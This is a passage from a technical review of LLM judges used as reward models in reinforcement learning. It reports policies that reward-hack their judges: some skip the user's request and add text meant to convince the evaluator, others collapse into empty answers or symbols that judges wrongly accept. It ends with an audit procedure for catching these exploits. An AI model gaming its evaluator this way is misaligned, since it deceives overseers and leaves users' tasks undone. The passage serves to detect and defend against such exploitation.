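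Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale compared judges with and without written reasoning in much longer training runs. Their gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning effort, scored responses from 0 to 9. These scored responses provided about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 judges.

The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for predicting the gold standard's score. Each judge then supplied rewards to three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B). Policy training lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours on 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and running a reasoning judge took another 32 GPUs. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold standard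 scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges repeated the pattern from 2022. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold standard rose and then fell. This happened with all four sizes of judge and all three policies. With larger judges, the peak was higher and the fall came later. The researchers tried four strengths of drift penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

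By contrast, policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges reached almost the highest possible score from their training judge, and their gold-standard scores kept rising too. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked higher than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but they still got worse afterwards.

The scores strongly favored reasoning judges. However, the scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggested that the policies had discovered a new way to score well. The researchers read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently left the user's request undone and added text designed to convince an evaluator that the response deserved a high score.

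GPT-OSS-120B, the gold standard, was already instructed to give very low marks to responses crafted to win a high score. The researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target this pattern, but it still failed to detect it.

The same policy also did well on Arena Hard, where a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but below o3 (92.4%). On the hard prompts it scored 39.1%. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored higher, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, and it also relied on misleading the evaluator. The Qwen policies didn't do as well on Arena Hard, which the researchers attribute to their different starting models.

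These results weaken any claim that a policy has improved when the only evidence is another language model's evaluation. Part of the evidence for RationaleRM, R-Align, RM-NLHF and RLLM comes from tests graded by language models. Nothing suggests that those policies misled their graders in this way, but the scores can't rule it out.

### What verifiable rewards contributed

The variations on the main experiment are more informative than its main result for anyone training a judge with verifiable rewards. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

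| Judge | Agreement | Policies according to the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria supplied | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
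| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-effort judge |
| 8B, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, distilled, full effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard poorly predicted how the policies trained against it turned out. The 14-billion-parameter judge that received criteria written by the gold standard for each request had the highest agreement, but policies trained against it ended in reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter distilled judge agreed with the gold standard less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge, yet policies trained against it kept improving.

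Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards didn't produce the difference. In the distilled judges, it mainly corrected the format of their outputs. Without distillation, it produced judges that reasoned at length and predicted scores fairly well. At 4 billion parameters, the two training methods differed by less than one point of agreement. But policies exploited the judges trained without distillation much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. The collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B fits this result, since that judge was also trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating written judgments.

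Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning. One explanation is that imitating this reasoning teaches the judge to check responses more thoroughly, which blocks the easier exploits. Another is that the judge also learns the gold standard's errors. A policy that learns to fool the judge would then also fool the gold standard and get a higher score from it.

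The misleading responses show that the judge and the gold standard shared at least one kind of mistake. The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone may therefore look worse than they are, because the gold standard doesn't share their particular mistakes. Some of the slow rise before step 700 may be real improvement, but only an independent evaluation of those earlier checkpoints could show how much.

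The experiment also doesn't directly compare generative judges with scalar ones. Its non-reasoning judges keep the language model's output layer and write a digit, and they learn from scores instead of preference pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on millions of curated pairs, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, might fail later or in a different way.

### An experiment that favoured judges without reasoning

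Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result on creative writing. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that picks the better of two stories without reasoning. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its labels to train smaller Qwen3 models as either answer-only judges, which learned to output A or B, or reasoning judges, which were trained with GRPO alone.

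On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges matched the gold standard's labels more often at every size. Training with GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with those labels from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training it to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning raised agreement only to 64.7%, perhaps because Qwen3 32B hadn't learned this gold standard's preferences.

The researchers then trained policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, and the judge chose between them to form a training pair. The researchers used the gold standard to compare the resulting policies and calculated an Elo rating for each, a score that rises with wins. On the usual Elo scale, a policy with a 135-point lead wins about 69% of comparisons.

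| Policy | Judge | Lead with the answer-only judge, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

When policies are compared at their best checkpoints, those trained with the answer-only judge came out ahead in seven of eight settings, clearly so in five. They also declined less afterwards, losing an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130, possibly because a stronger policy finds a judge's weaknesses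 sooner.

More training could make a judge more accurate but worse at supplying rewards. A reasoning judge matched 79.2% of the labels after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step checkpoint produced the better policy. This is a reason to try several checkpoints in policy training, not only the most accurate one.

Policies could get high ratings without writing well. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line. Another model, Qwen3 235B, compared the best outputs from the two kinds of training and chose the one from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show that either kind was better.

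In both experiments, the best judges worked like the gold standard. GPT-OSS-120B, the gold standard in one experiment, reasons before it scores, and the best judges there imitated its reasoning. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the gold standard answers immediately, and answer-only judges usually did best. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that these judges and the gold standard may share preferences left over from the original Qwen3 models. The experiments also differ in task and training method, so resemblance to the gold standard may not fully explain the results, but it is a good reason not to treat either result as a general ranking of judges.

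The reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone usually lost in both experiments, although they were more accurate on fixed data in Raychev's experiment. This result should worry builders most, because many generative reward models are trained this way.

The evidence on judge size is also mixed. In Raychev's experiment, larger answer-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. *EvoLM* (2026) found no benefit from larger judges when they graded against written criteria that improved along with the policy. Its 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored only 46.0% on RewardBench 2 but produced a policy that averaged 69.3%. Policies trained with larger judges, up to 32 billion parameters, averaged between 66.5% and 69.0%. Those gaps are small, but they suggest a modest judge can be enough when the criteria are good.

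### An Indic model trained against its own judge

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues at Gnani.AI (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, report that a policy picked up its judge's preferences although it was not meant to fool anyone. Gnani.AI builds a language model for English and eight Indian languages. For one unreleased version, the team used GRPO to train a generative judge with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active for each token. The judge reasons about two responses, scores each one and ranks them.

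The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a 235-billion-parameter judge. On the hard comparisons, it led 86.4 to 77.4. However, Google's Gemini Flash had labelled the Indic-language training pairs, and nobody had checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses. The program arranged them in a ring and compared each with its neighbours, which took 16 judgments instead of 120. Each response appeared once in first place and once in second, so position bias tended to cancel out. After only 20 training steps, the policy had changed a good deal:

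| Test | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | +13.2 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | +8.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | +5.8 |
| Instructions about an Indic text | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| Translation (FLORES-IN) | −17 |
| Short answers taken from a passage | −24 to −38 |

The gains on code, knowledge and science are more convincing than an Arena Hard score because those tests have checkable answers. But they partly recover earlier losses. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, lists the starting policy at 48.2 on LiveCodeBench and a sister model without its Indic training at 61.3. A gain of 13.2 points brings the policy back to about the sister model's level. The trained policy also left fewer answers empty or unfinished, which would raise its scores even if it solved problems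 no better than before.

The loss on short answers is mostly a change of form. The test measures how many words the answer shares with the expected one, using a score called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of the policy's words that belong to the expected answer, and *R* is the share of the expected words that the policy gave. If the expected answer has two words and the policy gives exactly those, F1 is 1. If the policy puts the same two words in a 14-word sentence, *R* is still 1 but *P* falls to 1/7, and F1 drops to 0.25. After training with the judge, the policy put its answers in sentences, which contained the correct words about as often as before.

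When asked to translate Indic text into English, the policy wrote in the right script 98.6% of the time before training and 24.5% afterwards, when it often copied the Indic text instead of translating it.

The judge read the complete answer, so it could see both problems. The researchers suggest that comparisons of helpfulness may favour a full sentence over a bare answer, but they haven't measured this. RM-Bench wouldn't reveal this preference, because it doesn't test whether a judge recognises when a user wants only two words.

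The damage to the policy's reasoning had a different cause. The judge was given only the final answers, so its scores didn't directly control how long the policy reasoned, and the length drifted. The researchers first added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores went up. Next they rewarded reasoning close to a target length. This shortened the reasoning by 60%, but the policy's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit, and the AIME score then barely changed, from 65.4 to 67.1 in the follow-up paper.

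The researchers also tried to protect the policy by mixing in tasks with verifiable rewards. They planned for 70% of the prompts to use the judge and 30% to use programs that check answers. But groups with identical rewards give GRPO no signal, and they turned out to be common. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that 16 attempts all have the same result is

$$p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$$

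The chance that all answers in a group receive the same score is 44% for a problem the policy solves 95% of the time, and practically zero for one it solves half the time. The program discarded between 35% and 49% of the groups with checkable answers but kept every group scored by the judge, because the judge's rankings never tied. The mixture that reached the policy was therefore closer to 80:20. The team stopped the run after 30 steps.

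Distillation worked better. The researchers trained the damaged policy to imitate the word probabilities of its earlier version, with no judge or other reward. On XQuAD-Indic, a test of short answers, Raj and colleagues measured an F1 of 50.4 before training against the judge, 17.7 afterwards and 47.1 after distillation. The distillation prompts were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no examples of the lost task, so the policy had evidently kept most of the ability and changed its behavior. Distillation also reversed some of the policy's gains on other tests. These results come from one development line and one judge, so another judge might encourage different behavior.

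### What human evaluation has tested

Human evaluation would avoid the main weakness of both the Meta and Yale experiment and Raychev's, but neither study did it systematically. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the researchers themselves noticed the misleading responses while reading about 100 examples from one policy.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained a policy on rewards from criteria written for each prompt, then had annotators compare it with the original model without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. A majority of four language models preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. Both groups favored the trained policy overall, but people saw no difference much more often than the models did.

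The annotators weren't experts, and the study didn't compare kinds of reward model. Frick and colleagues collected far more comparisons, with 12,190 Chatbot Arena votes, but their aim was to test benchmarks, not to compare scalar models with reasoning judges in long training runs. There seems to be no published experiment in which people rate policies trained for hundreds of steps against each kind of reward model, with both models built from the same labels.

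## Auditing a judge for exploitable errors before training

Researchers found most of the weaknesses described so far only after training a policy against the judge for hundreds of steps. A builder can find some of them in a few hours by testing the judge on responses that ordinary benchmarks leave out, such as empty ones.

### Accurate judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B judging whether each response matched a reference answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were the same short phrase, which introduced a line of reasoning but contained none. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's responses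 as correct.

The researchers then tested several judges with ten responses that contain no answer. Some were a blank or a single punctuation mark, and others were phrases that usually introduce a solution. They gave each judge these responses with questions and reference answers from five benchmarks. The false acceptance rate is the share of these responses that the judge marked correct. The last column of the table gives accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of judges that have a reference answer.

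| Judge | False acceptance, average | False acceptance, worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen2.5 72B is only 1.4 points less accurate than o1, but it accepts empty answers about eleven times as often. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because test sets contain few or no empty answers. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 test responses are empty and that a judge grades 95% of the others correctly. Its accuracy would be 95.0% if it rejected all five empty responses and 94.5% if it accepted them.

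Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models make this mistake even when they can see the correct answer because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5 72B's average false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school word problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition mathematics. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

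Having a judge reason before its verdict doesn't reliably reduce false acceptances. When the judges reasoned first and took a majority vote over five judgments, Qwen2.5 72B's false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Some newer models still have the fault. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a lone symbol as the answer to 84.7% of mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each of their 14 test patterns on at most 1.5% of problems.

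### Repairing the judge with negative examples

To repair this, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on examples of what to reject. They started with 160,000 existing judgments of ordinary answers. They then added 20,000 examples by having GPT-4o-mini solve problems step by step, keeping only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates what the problem asks for, and labelling it "no". They checked that none of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

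The resulting judges are called Master-RM. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% and 5.4%. They scored 94.5% and 95.2% on VerifyBench, so they hadn't simply learned to reject more answers.

A judge trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000 examples averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. Most of the improvement over untrained Qwen2.5 7B therefore seems to come from ordinary training as a judge, though the prompts also differed. The added examples mainly fixed the errors that remained.

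The researchers conclude that Master-RM can safely supply rewards, but they tested it on fixed responses, whereas a policy keeps producing new ones. They also easily found new exploits by searching for phrases similar in meaning to the known ones, and GPT-4o accepted some of these on up to half of the school word problems. No list of bad responses is complete, so a builder needs to know which of the remaining errors matter most.

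### Which errors a policy finds

Random errors do relatively little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Errors that a policy can trigger are much worse. In another experiment the review covers, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

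A policy can learn to trigger an error only if it sometimes produces the right kind of response and the judge then rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times a$$

To estimate how many undeserved rewards a pattern will earn per training step, multiply the number of responses by the share that show the pattern and the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time earns about 3 undeserved rewards. A pattern that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The second pattern has the higher error rate when the judge is tested alone, but the first is more likely to become common in the policy's responses during training.

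To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. One of seven judges compared each answer with a reference and supplied the only reward. A hidden program recorded whether the answer was really correct.

Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known exploitable patterns, too few for one to spread within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by responses containing the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, so a pattern that a judge readily accepted was common in one version and rare in another.

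Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false acceptance rate in 6 of these runs, and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In six more runs, with two planted patterns each to set the factors against each other, the pattern with the higher exposure won every time.

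A pattern's false acceptance rate predicted whether a policy would exploit it at all nearly as well as its exposure did. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. A builder who can't sample the policy can therefore still learn a good deal by testing the judge.

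### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on both kinds of problem, so the difference probably comes from how GRPO compares responses within a group.

GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are rewarded. In these runs, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

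An exploit also has to do better than the policy's ordinary answers. On average, an exploit's advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where *q* is the share of all the policy's responses that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. On hard problems, where *q* might be 0.20, the result is 1.0, and training reinforces the pattern. On easy problems, where *q* might be 0.65, it is −0.10, and training slowly removes the pattern. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, which could explain some of the difference.

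Removing easy prompts is still sensible, but it leaves the prompts on which a faulty judge is most dangerous.

### The more accurate of two related judges

One of the seven judges was a fine-tuned version of another. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. Both judges were tested with the same three starting policies, so the difference came from what they accepted. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an opening phrase on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

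Huang, Zeng and colleagues, who built the fine-tuned judge, had seen the same reversal in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of training a policy with this judge, the policy's reward jumped while a separate check by GPT-4o showed its answers getting worse. The policy had learned to output single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Training with the original judge caused no such collapse. Fine-tuning had apparently made the judge better at grading real answers but more likely to accept text that isn't an answer.

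### How far the exposure result reaches

Lyu and colleagues used one small policy and planted the patterns themselves. In the main runs, planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. Zhao's and Huang's teams saw exploitation without planting any patterns. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But none of these cases tests whether exposure would have predicted the pattern.

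All seven judges in the study compared an answer with a reference. A judge of condolence letters weighs preferences instead, so its exploitable errors are more likely to involve flattery or length than empty text. The idea behind exposure should also apply to such a judge, but the study didn't test this.

Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. When the researchers added a rule that rejected the winning pattern and repeated two runs, a different pattern took over, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. In several other runs, a second pattern displaced the first because the judge accepted it more often.

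### An audit procedure

1. **Measure false acceptance.** Collect responses that deserve no reward, such as blanks, symbols, random characters, opening phrases, bare claims to be correct and text posing as instructions to the judge. Show each kind to the judge on several hundred prompts, using the same prompt template and settings as in training. Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems. If a judge accepts nothing on 471 problems, its true rate is probably below 0.7%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also recommends testing checkers with unusual inputs before training. For a preference judge, count how often such a response beats one of the policy's ordinary responses. Also test ordinary responses with added praise for themselves, padding or decorative formatting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*,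 gave a judge known biases of this kind, and policies exploited them in six of eight settings.

2. **Sample the policy.** Use the exact checkpoint that will start training, and take about 16 responses to each of 250 prompts that are as hard as the training prompts. Count the patterns and multiply each count by the false acceptance rate. In Lyu's main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.9, or about 0.75% of the responses in a step. Treat this as a rough guide, because it comes from one small policy. Also read any wrong responses that the judge accepted, since they may reveal a pattern that isn't on the list. The evidence for this step comes mainly from Lyu's experiments. Gupta and Joshi add an independent result from arithmetic tasks, where the damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much advantage it gained from it.

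3. **Repair the judge and measure again.** Start with the pattern that has the highest exposure, but cover its whole family, since blocking a single pattern gained Lyu's team at most 20 steps. Master-RM is the best evidence for adding negative examples. For mathematics with reference answers, also try removing the question from the prompt. If the judge grades against written criteria, check those too. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before training starts. After any repair, measure how many good responses the judge rejects. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

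4. **Hold out a second evaluator.** Choose a stronger model from another family and never use its scores as rewards. It can be expensive, because it only grades a few hundred responses at a time. Have it judge overall quality as well as any written criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had three strong models compare a trained policy with its starting model on medical questions. With the training criteria in view, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Adding more model judges helps less than it seems to, because they share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes. People should therefore grade some responses too, especially since the gold standard in the Meta and Yale experiment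 missed the policy's deception.

5. **Read samples during training.** At each checkpoint, read the highest-scoring responses next to responses to the same prompts from early in training. A repeated phrase or a new habit of self-praise can look harmless in one response and become obvious across twenty. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted biases, automatic monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in three of six runs. An AI agent that compared early and late responses found it in all six. The judge's rationales may suggest why it gave a high score, but they aren't proof of the real reason.

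6. **Set a stopping rule before the run starts.** One reasonable rule is to stop when the second evaluator's score has fallen at two checkpoints in a row while the training score kept rising, and to return to the checkpoint that the second evaluator rated highest. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a policy on medical questions every 20 steps. The second evaluator's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A large gap between the two scores isn't enough reason to stop, because one evaluator may simply be stricter. A constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises.

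Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that takes less compute, for judges that use written criteria. They sample responses from the policy with the criteria in its prompt, then measure the probability the policy assigns to the same responses without the criteria. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With a weak judge, they stopped converging or moved apart again midway through training. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel of strong models rated the policy highest. The training judge's own score did not reveal this point because it kept rising almost to the end.

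### Applying the procedure to scalar models

Steps 4 to 6 apply unchanged to scalar models because they examine the policy's responses, not the judge's text. The evidence for these steps is at least as strong for scalar models, where Gao and colleagues first found the rise and fall in true quality.

For a scalar model, steps 1 and 2 need a different definition of an error, because the model outputs a score instead of accepting or rejecting a response. GRPO reinforces a response when it scores above its group's average. A builder can add a test response to groups of the policy's ordinary responses and measure how often it scores above their average. If the ordinary responses average 1.0, a blank response that scores −3.0 is harmless, but a padded version of a wrong answer that scores 1.6 would be reinforced. This frequency replaces the false acceptance rate in the exposure formula. Lyu and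 colleagues didn't test scalar models, so this version of the audit is an extrapolation.

For a scalar model, the negative examples in step 3 become preference pairs in which an ordinary response is ranked above an empty or padded one. Changes to the judging prompt don't apply, because the model has no written grading instructions.

Huang and colleagues give some reason to expect scalar models to resist empty answers better. They trained a policy with a judge that output only "correct" or "incorrect", without reasoning, and the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They suggest that a judge that reasons produces more text for a misleading response to influence. But their judge had a reference answer. In the Meta and Yale experiment on open-ended requests, policies exploited every judge that didn't reason, so a scalar model for such tasks needs the full audit.
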